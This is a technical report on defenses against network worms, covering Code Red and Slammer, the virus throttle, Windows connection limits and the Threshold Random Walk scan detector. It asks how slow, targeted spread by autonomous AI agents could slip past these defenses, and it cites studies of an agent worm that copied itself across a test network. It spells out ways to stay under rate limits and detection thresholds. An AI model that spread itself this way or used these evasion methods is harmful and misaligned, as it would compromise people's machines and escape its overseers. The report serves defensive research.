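# Network defenses built against fast worms, and what can catch slow, targeted spread by AI agents

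## Why fast worms are noisy and a well-informed intruder is not

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network without human help. The first worm to do widespread damage appeared in 1988, but much of the research on stopping worms dates from the years after 2001, when Code Red spread through the Internet's vulnerable machines in hours and Slammer later did so in minutes. Researchers then worked on connection rate limiting, which caps how many new machines a computer can contact in a given time. They also built scan detectors, which flag a source as a scanner based on its pattern of connection attempts, and network telescopes, which record traffic sent to blocks of unused addresses.

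All of these tools measure the side effects of a search. Code Red and Slammer carried no list of victims, so they had to try addresses until something answered. An intruder who already knows which machines exist can skip the search and move to a few of them a day. Human intruders have long been able to work this way. AI agents, language models that plan and act through software tools over many steps, may be able to do so without a human operator.

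### Connection attempts and scanning

These worms used IPv4 addresses, which are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. Most web and mail traffic runs over TCP, a protocol in which two machines complete a short exchange before any data passes. The source sends a SYN packet, the target answers with a SYN-ACK, and the source confirms with an ACK (Twycross and Williamson, 2003, *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*). A machine that does not offer the requested service normally refuses with an RST packet. If no machine uses the address, or a firewall discards the packet, the source receives no reply and repeats its SYN for a while before giving up.

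Scanning means trying many addresses or ports (the numbered endpoints where services receive traffic) to find machines that answer. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver noted in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that most attempts in a scan of the whole Internet get no answer.

A typical worm scans for a machine with a particular flaw, exploits the flaw to run its own code there, and transfers a copy of itself, which starts scanning too. This process requires no information about the network the worm is in. Code Red ran 99 parallel threads on each infected server, each generating random addresses and attacking whatever it found.

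### How fast the scanning worms grew

Staniford and colleagues described Code Red with an equation from epidemiology. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the very start. As the outbreak proceeds, a share *a* of those finds are machines that already carry the worm, so the yield per infected machine falls to *K*(1 − *a*). Multiplying by the infected share gives

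d*a*/d*t* = *K a* (1 − *a*)

The solution is the logistic curve *a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Growth is exponential at first and slows when few vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, spelled out what determines *K* (they write it as β). If *N* machines are vulnerable, a random probe reaches one of them with probability *N*/2^32. An infected machine that sends *r* probes per unit of time therefore has

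*K* = *rN*/2^32

An outbreak's growth depends on the probe rate and the number of vulnerable machines. For Code Red's main outbreak on 19 July 2001, the fit gave *K* = 1.8 per hour. When the same code became active again on 1 August, the fit gave about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues took the drop to mean that administrators had fixed somewhat more than half of the vulnerable servers in between.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) counted more than 359,000 machines infected in less than fourteen hours during the July outbreak, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. They estimated that each machine sent roughly 11 probes a second. Other published figures differ, but not enough to put the order of magnitude in doubt. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the later worm, gives about 6 probes a second for Code Red and a population that doubled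 about every 40 minutes, while *K* = 1.8 implies doubling every 23 minutes.

Slammer followed on 25 January 2003 and was about a hundred times faster. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software with a single 404-byte packet over UDP, a protocol that has no opening handshake. Code Red's threads spent most of their time waiting for replies, but a machine infected with Slammer sent packets as fast as its connection could carry them, averaging about 4,000 a second in the early phase. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm reached its full rate of more than 55 million scans per second in about three minutes and infected over 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at least 75,000 in all. The equation fits Slammer well too. With *r* = 4,000 per second and *N* = 75,000, it predicts that the number of infected machines doubles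 every 10 seconds, and the slides give an observed value of about 8.5 seconds.

People could not keep up with either worm. After Code Red, it took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most of the affected machines. People responded quickly to Slammer, and many sites blocked the worm's port within an hour. The blocking relieved congested links but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already reached nearly all of its victims before the first filters went up. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded that detection and response had to be automatic. The simulations in *Internet Quarantine* also indicated that a containment system had to react within minutes, without waiting for a person.

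### 57,000 probes against one

The speed of these worms was partly a consequence of how little they had to go on. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 2^32 addresses, a random scanner needs on average

4,294,967,296 / 75,000 ≈ 57,000

probes to hit one of them. At 4,000 probes a second that takes 14 seconds. At one probe a second it takes 16 hours, and at one a minute about 40 days. A random scanner that wants to get anywhere on the open Internet has to be fast.

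The worm's failed probes reveal it. Each of the 57,000 probes goes to an address the infected machine has probably never contacted before, and nearly all of them fail. If the worm uses TCP, the failures are visible as refused or unanswered connections. A few hundred of the probes will land in any network telescope that covers 1/256 of the address space.

An intruder with a list of real machines that run the vulnerable software needs about one attempt per success. A less precise list requires more attempts. Staniford and colleagues estimated that about 26 percent of the web servers on a complete list would have been open to a new flaw in Microsoft's server software, so an intruder would have needed about four attempts per success. Even then, every attempt would have connected, because every machine on the list was live and running a web server.

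The growth equation shows how much this knowledge helps an intruder. For a random scanner, *K* = *rN*/2^32. If every probe reaches a susceptible machine, *K* equals *r*. *Internet Quarantine* mentions this limiting case as a very improbable stroke of luck for a random worm. An intruder with a perfect list could match Code Red's early growth with about two attempts per hour from each machine, while Code Red needed more than 20,000.

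The figure of 57,000 applies to Slammer's victims on the open Internet. Addresses inside an organization are more densely filled. If a company has 5,000 machines in a block of 65,536 addresses, a random scanner will find a live machine every 13 probes or so. Code Red II, a separate worm of August 2001, benefited from this density by choosing three eighths of its targets from its own block of 65,536 addresses and half from the larger block around that. It therefore spread rapidly through internal networks once it was past the firewall. Knowing the targets is a much smaller advantage inside an organization, though it still spares an intruder the dozen or so misses a random scanner makes for each machine it finds. This smaller advantage is the one that applies to lateral movement, in which an intruder passes from one machine or account to another within the same network.

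### Two assumptions

Worms like Code Red and Slammer made it reasonable to assume that an intruder is fast and does not know where its targets are. A random scanner has to be fast because it lacks this information, so defenders could measure either trait.

Twycross and Williamson based their defense on the speed of worms. Antivirus software of the time recognized malicious programs by fragments of their code, so skilled people had to write a new signature for every new worm. Twycross and Williamson argued that a worm's author can write the program in a vast number of ways, but that it can behave in far fewer ways if it is to spread quickly. Their virus throttle, the best-known design for connection rate limiting, delays connections to new destinations, meaning machines that the sender has not contacted recently. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung,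 Milito and Paxson, 2008) likewise starts from the abnormal rate at which a fast worm contacts new destinations.

Other detectors look for failed connections. A scanner has far more of these than a legitimate user does, because it doesn't know which addresses have machines behind them or which machines offer the service it wants. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) set out to identify scanners quickly without flagging harmless sources. A detector's false alarm rate, the share of harmless events or machines it flags, can stay low as long as worms and ordinary computers behave very differently. Twycross and Williamson found such a difference between a computer in normal use, which often contacts no more than one new destination a second, and Nimda, another worm of 2001, which tried a hundred or more.

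A defense may also rely on both assumptions. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined a test for scanners with connection rate limiting. A network telescope receives packets only if the worm doesn't know which addresses are in use, and it receives them soon only if the worm spreads fast.

Some tools assume that an attack is fast and others that it is untargeted, so an intruder who violates only one assumption can still be caught by a tool that depends on the other. Staniford and colleagues described a hypothetical "flash worm" that starts with a complete list of servers and could infect almost all of the vulnerable ones in under thirty seconds. Because it is targeted, it would produce few failed connections, but a rate limiter could still catch its burst of new destinations. They also considered a random scan spread over several months. Its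 failed connections would be too far apart for most intrusion detection systems of 2002 to link, but a sensor with a longer memory might link them.

### Slow spread

In the rest of this report, "slow spread" means spread that is both low-rate, reaching a few new machines a day, and targeted at machines known to exist. Staniford and colleagues recognized the difficulty of detecting such spread in the same 2002 paper, where they discussed "contagion" worms. These would travel only along connections that users make anyway, from a web server to a visiting browser and from there to the next server. They expected automatic defenses to react to machines whose traffic becomes unusually rapid and diverse, but a contagion worm would cause almost no such change. They thought other means, such as software that checks files for unexpected changes, might find it.

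*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about worms that find their next victims in information stored on the current one. The 1988 worm did this by reading the lists of other hosts that machines kept. Each infected machine needs to contact only a few others, and these are probably normal destinations for it because its records already listed them. The traffic may look ordinary from one machine even when the pattern across the whole network does not. The paper suggested that detection might need sensors spread widely over the network.

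Slowness also affects dwell time, the time between a compromise and its discovery. Slammer was obvious because it kept sending out a flood of packets. Moore, Paxson and colleagues thought that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

Weaver and colleagues were somewhat reassured by how much work it would take to make a worm use information about neighboring machines. Random scanning code works against any service, so an author can reuse it with each new flaw. But each application stores information about neighboring machines in a different place and format, so a worm's author would have to write a separate tool to extract each kind. A worm that follows a fixed script can use only the sources its author foresaw.

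An AI agent weakens that constraint because it can use text that nobody prepared for it. It could choose its next machine by reading a setup guide that names the backup server, a configuration file with the address of a database, or a log that shows which machines connect to each other. Agents already do this kind of reading routinely in legitimate work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that current platforms keep persistent workspaces, read and write local files, and load configuration files directly into the model's context.

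The closest thing to a direct test is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). The agent started on one compromised machine and had no human help afterwards. It ran commands, read their output and could write new scripts for each target. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the agent ran fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, and it used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended.

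This is good evidence that an agent can adapt to what it reads, but weak evidence about stealth, because the researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and did not optimize the worm to stay hidden. The worm infected about three new machines a day, which is very slow compared with Code Red. But rate limiters and scan detectors count connection attempts, and the infection rate doesn't show how many attempts the agent made to reach each machine.

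## Limiting how fast a machine can contact new machines

Connection rate limiting acts on the sending machine and counts each new destination, whether or not the connection would succeed. Williamson, at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, proposed the virus throttle in *Throttling Viruses* in 2002. He had observed that an uninfected machine makes connections more slowly than an infected one and often returns to machines it contacted recently. A limit that applied only to new destinations could therefore be strict without hindering most users.

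### The algorithm

The version that Twycross and Williamson built and tested in 2003 ran inside the Linux kernel, just above the network card's driver, where it could intercept every outgoing packet. It looked for SYN packets, because every TCP connection begins with one. For each source address, it kept a "working set" of up to five recent destinations and a "delay queue" of SYN packets waiting to leave.

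1. If a packet's destination is in the working set, the packet leaves at once.
2. If the destination is not in the set but the set holds fewer than five addresses, the throttle adds the address and the packet leaves at once.
3. If the destination is not in the set and the set is full, the packet joins the delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the packet at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That address enters the working set and displaces the oldest one. If the queue is empty and the set is full, the throttle removes the oldest address anyway, which makes room for one new destination.
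5. If the queue reaches 100 packets, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts from the machine.

Suppose a machine has been idle for a while, so its working set holds four addresses and has room for one more. A program then opens connections to eight new machines at once. The first connection takes the free place and goes through immediately. The other seven leave at one-second intervals, so the last is about seven seconds late. Meanwhile, the machine can open any number of connections to the five addresses in the working set.

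Any limit based on behavior will sometimes catch harmless programs. The throttle delays excess packets instead of dropping them, so a program that briefly exceeds the allowance still gets its connections, often so soon that the user doesn't notice. Twycross and Williamson argued that this made the throttle tolerant of false alarms. If the queue of delayed packets reaches 100, the throttle cuts the machine off. They chose that figure after observing that the queue rarely grew beyond a handful of packets in normal use.

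The throttle stops an infected machine from infecting others but doesn't keep a worm out, so whoever installs it mainly protects other people's machines.

### How quickly it stops a worm

If a program tries *r* new destinations a second and the throttle releases one a second, the queue grows by *r* − 1 packets a second. It reaches its limit after about

*t* = 100 / (*r* − 1) seconds

Twycross and Williamson measured this time on a small test network with Nimda, Slammer and a test worm whose scan rate they could set. The test worm had no exploit and copied no files, so it could not spread by itself. For Slammer they used a UDP version of the throttle that treats each outgoing packet as a connection attempt. The table compares their measurements with the formula.

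| Program | Attempts per second | Measured stopping time (s) | 100/(*r* − 1) (s) | Connections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 | 5.26 | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 | 2.56 | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Test worm | 150 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1 |
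| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |

The formula is close at 20 and 40 attempts a second but too high at all the faster rates in the table. Uneven sending probably explains most of the gap. The test worm set to 200 attempts a second put 100 packets in the queue within 0.02 seconds, which requires sending 5,000 a second, so it must have sent its packets in bursts. The throttle also counted repeated SYN packets as separate attempts, which fills the queue sooner. Nimda's rate is uncertain because the paper's text gives about 200 connections a second and its table gives 120, but the throttle stopped it in a quarter of a second.

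The number of connections that got out matters more than how long it took to stop the worm. Only one got out from Nimda, and only five from even the slowest test worm. A worm that scans at random is very unlikely to find a victim in five tries.

### Partial deployment

Twycross and Williamson next released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and varied how many had the throttle, running each setting ten times. With no throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes on average to infect all 16. With throttles on 25 or 50 percent of the machines, the time hardly changed; they reported a slight decrease, which may just be chance. With throttles on 75 percent, the worm had reached only about half the machines after 20 minutes and still hadn't infected all 16 after 70 minutes. With throttles on all the machines, it didn't spread at all.

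Network traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter with 25 percent of the machines throttled, by more than half with 50 percent, and by about nine-tenths with 75 percent.

The results differ because a throttled machine can still be infected by an unthrottled one. At 50 percent deployment, eight machines could scan at full speed, and a few scanners can reach every address on a network this small. The trial shows that the throttle works when every machine has it, but is weak evidence of how partial deployment would affect a large network.

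Wong, Wang and colleagues (2004) found in *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* that filters on individual machines or on edge routers, which connect a local network to the outside, slow a worm only in proportion to the number of machines or routers that have them. In the growth equation, *K* falls to *K*(1 − *q*) if a share *q* of the infected machines can no longer spread the worm. At 75 percent deployment, Slammer's population would have doubled every 34 seconds instead of every 8.5. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, so the worm would have needed roughly nine minutes instead of a little over two, which is still too fast for people to respond.

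Wong and colleagues found that limits on backbone routers worked much better, slowing the worm about as much as limits on every machine whose traffic the routers carried. But these limits affect only traffic that crosses the backbone, so they cannot slow lateral movement inside an organization.

### 86,400 new destinations a day

The formula gives no stopping time when *r* is 1 or less, because the queue empties at least as fast as it fills. The throttle therefore permits one new destination a second indefinitely, or 86,400 a day.

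A limit of one new destination per second would greatly slow a worm that scans the open Internet at random, largely because such a worm wastes nearly all of its attempts. With Slammer's 75,000 vulnerable machines, the number of infections would double about every 11 hours. The limit would slow an intruder with an accurate list much less. A single machine could contact all 5,000 computers in a company in 83 minutes.

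The throttle caps how many new machines a computer can contact in a short period, and slow spread stays far below that cap. An intruder that contacts 20 new machines a day makes one contact every 72 minutes on average, and the throttle would allow 4,320 times as many. If all 20 contacts happened in the same second, the queue would reach about a fifth of its limit and then drain. The throttle also does not count connections to machines already in the working set, such as a file server that the compromised computer uses all day.

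Lowering the limit would help only if harmless machines also contacted few new destinations. A limit of 20 new destinations a day would stop most people from browsing the web. The limit can be somewhat tighter if it covers a longer period, because a burst of contacts that looks unusual over one second may be normal over an hour. It must still be higher than the number of new destinations ordinary computers contact in that period.

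### Email and instant messaging

Some kinds of traffic are regular enough to allow a much lower limit. Williamson adapted the throttle to email in 2003, reasoning that a virus sends messages at a much higher rate than a person does, and to different addresses. There was also a version for instant messaging. At the 2003 Virus Bulletin conference, Neal Hindocha and Eric Chien argued that malware could spread very quickly over instant messaging and that throttling was unlikely to stop it. Williamson and Parry responded with data on the normal use of a messaging server with 710 users, and concluded that throttling would slow and stop such malware. From the users' contact lists, they also found that even without a throttle, the malware would spread more slowly and reach fewer users than Hindocha and Chien had predicted.

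*IM security*, an article by Williamson in SC Media, describes how this version works. People chat with a small, slowly changing group of contacts, and the size of that group depends little on how many names are on their list. The throttle tracks recent contacts and blocks messages once a user has written to too many people outside the group. In Williamson's example, the group has five members and the user can write to two other people a day. If a worm picks names at random from a list of 50, nine out of ten will be outside the group, so it will exceed the limit almost immediately.

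Such a worm is targeted, so a scan detector would count few failures, but the throttle can still stop it because the worm sends to many people in a short time. The limit of two new contacts a day is also low enough to affect slow spread, since an intruder that wrote to 20 new people a day would exceed it tenfold. However, the throttle does not count messages to the user's regular contacts, so malware that spread only to them would not trigger it.

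With its stricter limit, the messaging throttle also has to block excess messages rather than delay them, because a one-second delay makes little difference to someone who is allowed two new contacts a day. Williamson expected the vast majority of users to notice little and suggested changing the settings for the few who were blocked.

### Legitimate software that contacts many machines

In early trials, Twycross and Williamson installed the throttle on several researchers' computers and heard no complaints. They also recorded traffic from an 80-port switch on HP's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. Most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle did not mistake any legitimate traffic for a worm. They called these results preliminary, and the data came only from HP, which later sold the throttle as a product.

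HP's manual for a later range of switches lists protocols and applications that are unsuitable for the throttle because they send broad bursts of traffic. The list includes NetBIOS and WINS, which Windows computers used to find one another by name, as well as notification services, peer-to-peer file sharing and the scanners that administrators use to manage a network. A management scanner that tried to contact 200 machines at once would fill the delay queue just as a worm would, and the original throttle would cut it off.

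An administrator can exempt such a machine, but the throttle then does not limit an intruder who takes it over. An intruder could also reach many other machines from a management server.

### From HP switches to Windows

HP sold the throttle both as server software and as a switch feature. CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms* reported that the server version came in a $149 add-on for HP's ProLiant line. It blocked a suspect machine's network connections and alerted an administrator, and HP claimed that it typically responded within milliseconds. Datamation reported that owners of HP's ProCurve 5300xl switch could download the throttle for free. It quoted an HP marketing director as saying that Slammer had infected 74,855 systems in about half an hour and that the throttle could have prevented this. Given Wong and colleagues' findings on partial deployment, preventing it would have required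 most of the vulnerable machines on the Internet to be behind a throttle.

Limiting connections at the switch has a clear advantage over using software on the infected machine, because an intruder with enough control of the machine could turn the software off. HP's switch feature, called connection-rate filtering, could send a warning, slow the machine's connections or block them. But HP's *Virus Throttling (5300xl Switches Only)* explains that the feature applied only to traffic that the switch routed between virtual local networks, or VLANs, the groups into which a switch divides its machines. An intruder could therefore move between machines in the same VLAN without the filter counting those connections.

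Practical problems could also discourage use. In *5308xl virus throttling freezes switch* (2006), a forum user reported that a switch froze when the filter was on, and froze sooner at the filter's most aggressive setting. This is one customer's experience, but an administrator might well leave the filter off if they considered a frozen switch worse than an occasional worm.

In 2004, Microsoft introduced a related limit to far more computers with Windows XP Service Pack 2. It allowed ten "half-open" outgoing TCP connections at a time, those for which the computer had sent a SYN but not yet received an answer. Windows queued further attempts and released them at a fixed rate, as CodeProject describes. According to an explanation reproduced in EventTracker's *Event Id 4226*, apparently from someone at Microsoft, the 2004 Sasser worm would have taken much longer to spread if the limit had already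 been in place.

The Windows limit depends on failed connections more than the virus throttle does. With ten half-open connections allowed at once, a program can make only one attempt every two seconds if each attempt goes unanswered and stays half-open for 20 seconds. If every target answers within a hundredth of a second, the program can make a thousand attempts a second. The limit therefore slowed a program that was guessing addresses but barely affected one that knew which machines were there.

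The limit affected some legitimate software. In September 2004, SpeedGuide, a website about broadband connections, warned that it could slow servers and file-sharing programs, and offered a program to change or remove it. 10-Strike told customers in *System limitations on scanning TCP/IP opened ports* that the limit could slow the company's network-monitoring software. According to Microsoft's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit* (2009), Service Pack 2 for Windows Vista and for Windows Server 2008 turned the limit off by default, though administrators could turn it back on through a registry setting. The article doesn't give a reason for the change.

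Some rate limits depend on how often a machine's connections fail. Schechter and colleagues gave each machine an allowance that grew when its connections succeeded and shrank when they failed. Later, *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) offered more compact ways to count failures, so that a router could slow only the machines that had too many. It cites an experiment in which only 0.4 percent of connections to random addresses on the standard web port succeeded. Such a limit can be lenient with a busy machine whose connections mostly succeed, but it is also lenient with an intruder who has a good list of targets.

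It is hard to tell how widely networks use these limits in 2026, because product manuals describe what equipment can do, not how many customers turn it on. HP kept the throttle in several later switch models. Extreme Networks describes a related feature, Flow Setup Throttling, which limits the number of new traffic flows on each switch port. It is mainly meant to contain denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic and are still easy to recognize by their rate.

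### What the limit still prevents

*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* argues that throttling slows an epidemic enough for patching and clean-up to take effect, though it does not end the epidemic. Throttling works on a network of any shape, provided that normal traffic differs significantly from the traffic of a spreading worm. The paper suggests that rate limits could help against any attack that moves faster than people can respond.

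This reasoning applies to an AI agent whenever the agent acts at machine speed. An agent that doesn't know its surroundings may run an ordinary scanning tool, which produces a burst of connections much like a worm's. At 1,000 addresses a second, a scan of a block of 65,536 would take about a minute, but the throttle would cut the machine off after about a tenth of a second. At one address a second, which the throttle permits, the same scan would take more than 18 hours. The throttle would raise no alarm at that rate, so analysts or other sensors would have to notice the scan, but they would have those 18 hours to do it.

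## Recognizing scanners by counts and by failed connections

Unlike the virus throttle, a scan detector can use the outcome of each connection attempt, but the earliest detectors only counted destinations. The Network Security Monitor, a research system from 1990, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within a set time. Early versions of Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, used the same kind of rule. When Jung and colleagues tested Snort in 2004, its default was five addresses within 60 seconds.

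Detection under such a rule depends on the scanner's speed. A source that contacts four new addresses a minute never meets Snort's condition, although it reaches 5,760 addresses in a day. An administrator can lengthen the window or lower the count, but the rule will then flag more busy, harmless sources, such as proxies that relay many users' traffic and crawlers that fetch pages for search engines. Even at the default setting, 38.5 percent of Snort's alarms on one of the test networks were false.

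Bro, the intrusion detection system now called Zeek, counted the addresses that each source tried to contact, but for common services such as web and mail it counted only those where the attempt failed. It flagged a source at 100 addresses by default, but the two sites that Jung and colleagues studied had lowered the threshold to 20. One of those sites, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL), also blocked the sources that Bro flagged. Its staff reported that intruders usually compromised a machine within a few hours when the blocking failed, and within days or weeks when it worked.

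No fixed number of failed connections separated scanners from ordinary visitors, because scanners worked at very different speeds. A threshold low enough to catch most of the known scanners would have been far below 20, and it would also have flagged many sources that might have been harmless. The share of attempts that failed divided the sources much more sharply. Most of the sources that Bro had not flagged reached a live service either on every attempt or never.

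### Threshold Random Walk

Jung and colleagues based a new test, Threshold Random Walk, on this difference. It watches connections coming into a network and considers only a source's first attempt to reach each address. The attempt succeeds if the target answers with a SYN-ACK, and fails if the target refuses or nothing replies. The test compares two hypotheses about the source:

- *H*₀: the source is harmless, and each attempt succeeds with probability *θ*₀.
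- *H*₁: the source is a scanner, and each attempt succeeds with a lower probability *θ*₁.

After each attempt, the test updates a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the scanner hypothesis explains the outcomes so far:

Λ = Pr(outcomes | *H*₁) / Pr(outcomes | *H*₀)

The ratio starts at 1. If attempts succeed or fail independently, each success multiplies it by *θ*₁/*θ*₀, which is less than 1, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀), which is greater than 1. The ratio moves up and down in steps on a logarithmic scale, hence the name.

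The operator chooses two error limits. *α* is the highest acceptable probability of flagging a harmless source, and *β* is the lowest acceptable probability of detecting a scanner. The statistician Abraham Wald had worked out in the 1940s how to turn such limits into thresholds:

- If Λ ≥ *β*/*α*, label the source a scanner.
- If Λ ≤ (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*), label it harmless.
- Otherwise, wait for the next attempt.

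The upper threshold limits false alarms because any sequence of outcomes that reaches it is at least *β*/*α* times as probable for a scanner as for a harmless source. Adding the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the test is at least *β*/*α* times as likely to flag a scanner as a harmless source. The probability of flagging a scanner can't exceed 1, so the probability of flagging a harmless source is at most *α*/*β*.

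Jung and colleagues used *θ*₀ = 0.8, *θ*₁ = 0.2, *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.99. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. The thresholds are 0.99/0.01 = 99 and 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101. Three straight failures bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, so the test flags the source. Four straight successes bring it to 1/256, so the test labels the source harmless. With these settings, the test reaches a verdict once failures outnumber successes by four or successes outnumber failures by four. If a source fails three times, succeeds once and then fails twice more, the ratio runs 4, 16, 64, 16, 64, 256, and the test flags the source at the sixth attempt.

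### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues developed the test on six sets of connection records and evaluated it on two more, each covering 24 hours. One came from LBL, which had about 5,900 active machines across some 132,000 addresses, and the other from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which had 217 active machines on 512 addresses. The results exclude sources that contacted fewer than four addresses, because the test needs at least four attempts to reach a verdict.

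| Type of source | LBL: flagged / total | ICSI: flagged / total |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners that Bro had flagged | 122 / 122 | 7 / 7 |
| Web worms that Bro had identified | 27 / 32 | 45 / 51 |
| Sources trying ports often used in attacks on Windows | 13,059 / 13,257 | none |
| Other suspected scanners | 659 / 692 | 234 / 236 |
| Apparently harmless | 33 / 2,811 | 0 / 96 |

The test caught every scanner that Bro had caught, and caught them sooner. At LBL it needed an average of four addresses, while Bro's counting rule needed about 21. Snort's rule found only 63 of the 121 scanners in the same comparison.

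Of the 33 false alarms at LBL, 29 came from web crawlers and proxies. It is debatable whether these were mistakes, because a crawler does search the site, and a proxy may pass on both ordinary visits and attacks. Three others came from machines that responded to connections from inside the laboratory by sending identification requests. The test can avoid that error by ignoring failures from a source that a local machine contacted first.

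The figures for "other suspected scanners" are weaker evidence. Jung and colleagues had no independent record of which sources were scanning, so they classed an unexplained source as suspect if connections to at least 80 percent of the addresses it tried had failed. Their test also relies on failed connections, so it was almost bound to flag these sources, and they call their own argument "nearly circular". The comparison on scanners that Bro had already identified doesn't have this problem, though Bro's rule also depended partly on failures.

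The test reached no decision on the five worms at LBL and six at ICSI that it didn't flag. They had scanned slowly, and none had tried more than six addresses during the day. The table omits worms that tried fewer than four addresses. If they are included, the test detected 27 of 37 worms (about 73 percent) at LBL and 45 of 69 (about 65 percent) at ICSI.

### What the test needs to know

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on time. A source that fails once an hour crosses the threshold at its fourth attempt, the same as one that fails a hundred times a second. Scanning slowly is therefore not enough to evade the test, as long as the detector keeps the source's record.

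In practice, detectors discard old records to save memory. The version of Threshold Random Walk in Bro 1.4 deleted a source's ratio half an hour after its last update, according to *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011), so a source with one failed connection an hour would have started again from 1 each time. Alsaleh and van Oorschot extended the period to a day in their own experiments to catch slower scanners. Other methods, such as SPICE, look for links between packets over days or weeks but need far more computation.

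Knowledge is a more basic problem. Wald's theory gives the approximate number of attempts that the test needs to reach a verdict on a scanner:

E[*N* | *H*₁] ≈ [*β* ln(*β*/*α*) + (1 − *β*) ln((1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*))] / [*θ*₁ ln(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) + (1 − *θ*₁) ln((1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀))]

The numerator is the average distance to the threshold that ends the test, and the denominator is the average distance that one attempt covers. With the settings above, the result is 5.4 attempts. If scanners succeed 40 percent of the time instead of 20, and the operator sets *θ*₁ to match, the result rises to 11.8. The formula is approximate because it ignores how far the last step overshoots the threshold. In the worked case, where the fourth failure takes the ratio to 256, past the threshold of 99, an exact calculation gives 6.6 attempts. The scanners at LBL took about four because nearly all of their attempts failed.

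An operator who leaves the settings alone has a worse problem, because a source that succeeds more than half the time drifts toward the "harmless" verdict. If a source succeeds with probability *p*, the logarithm of the ratio changes by an average of (1 − 2*p*) ln 4 per attempt, which is negative when *p* is above one half. An intruder with an accurate list of live servers would be judged harmless after four contacts, and the version that Jung and colleagues evaluated then stopped testing the source.

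One source at LBL shows how little evidence the test has in such a case. It made short, successful web connections to five servers and one failed attempt to connect to a port that attackers often target. The test labeled the source harmless, but Jung and colleagues could not tell whether it was.

### Testing machines inside the network

Threshold Random Walk judges outsiders, but a compromised machine inside the network has usually behaved normally until the moment of infection. Its earlier successful connections would lower the ratio and delay the alarm. Schechter and colleagues solved this in 2004 by running the test backward from the newest attempt, so that it can reach a verdict before it gets to the older, innocent ones. The detector doesn't have to store the whole history, because the following rule raises an alarm in the same cases:

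Λ*ₙ* = max(1, Λ*ₙ*₋₁ × *φ*)

Here *φ* is the factor for a success or a failure. Successes can cancel earlier failures, but the ratio can't fall below 1, so a machine can't build up credit against later failures.

Schechter and colleagues set *θ*₀ = 0.7, *θ*₁ = 0.1, *α* = 0.00005 and *β* = 0.99. They made *α* so small because the detector in effect starts a new test with every connection to a new destination. These values put the alarm threshold at 0.99/0.00005 = 19,800. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3, and each success divides it by 7. Nine failures in a row bring the ratio to 19,683, just below the threshold, so the tenth triggers the alarm.

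The detector must wait for an answer before it can call an attempt a failure. Schechter and colleagues set that wait at three seconds, in which a fast worm could try thousands of addresses. They therefore added a form of connection rate limiting based on credits:

1. Each machine starts with ten credits and pays one for every new destination it tries.
2. If the connection succeeds, the machine receives two credits.
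3. A machine with no credits cannot try new destinations, but it receives one credit after four seconds.
4. A machine with more than ten credits loses up to a third of them each second, though its balance never falls below ten for this reason.

If connections succeed with probability *θ*, each attempt adds 2*θ* − 1 credits on average, so the balance grows only if more than half of the attempts succeed. Machines steadily lose surplus credits, so a worm that infects a busy machine does not start with a large balance.

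In two traces from an Internet provider, with 404 and 451 active machines, the combined system detected 11 of 12 infected machines, and the virus throttle detected five. The difference was largest for slow scanners. The combined system flagged two of them after ten new destinations each, while the throttle allowed 102 and 526. The throttle also noticeably delayed 143 uninfected machines that ran no file-sharing software, and the credit system delayed none of these.

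The throttle did raise fewer false alarms. It flagged only five harmless machines, all running peer-to-peer software, which exchanges files directly between users' computers. The combined system flagged 23 harmless machines, 17 of them because their peer-to-peer software tried to contact many peers that had gone offline. Of the other six, three had probably been resending mail to servers that were down, and three had been browsing when a remote network failed.

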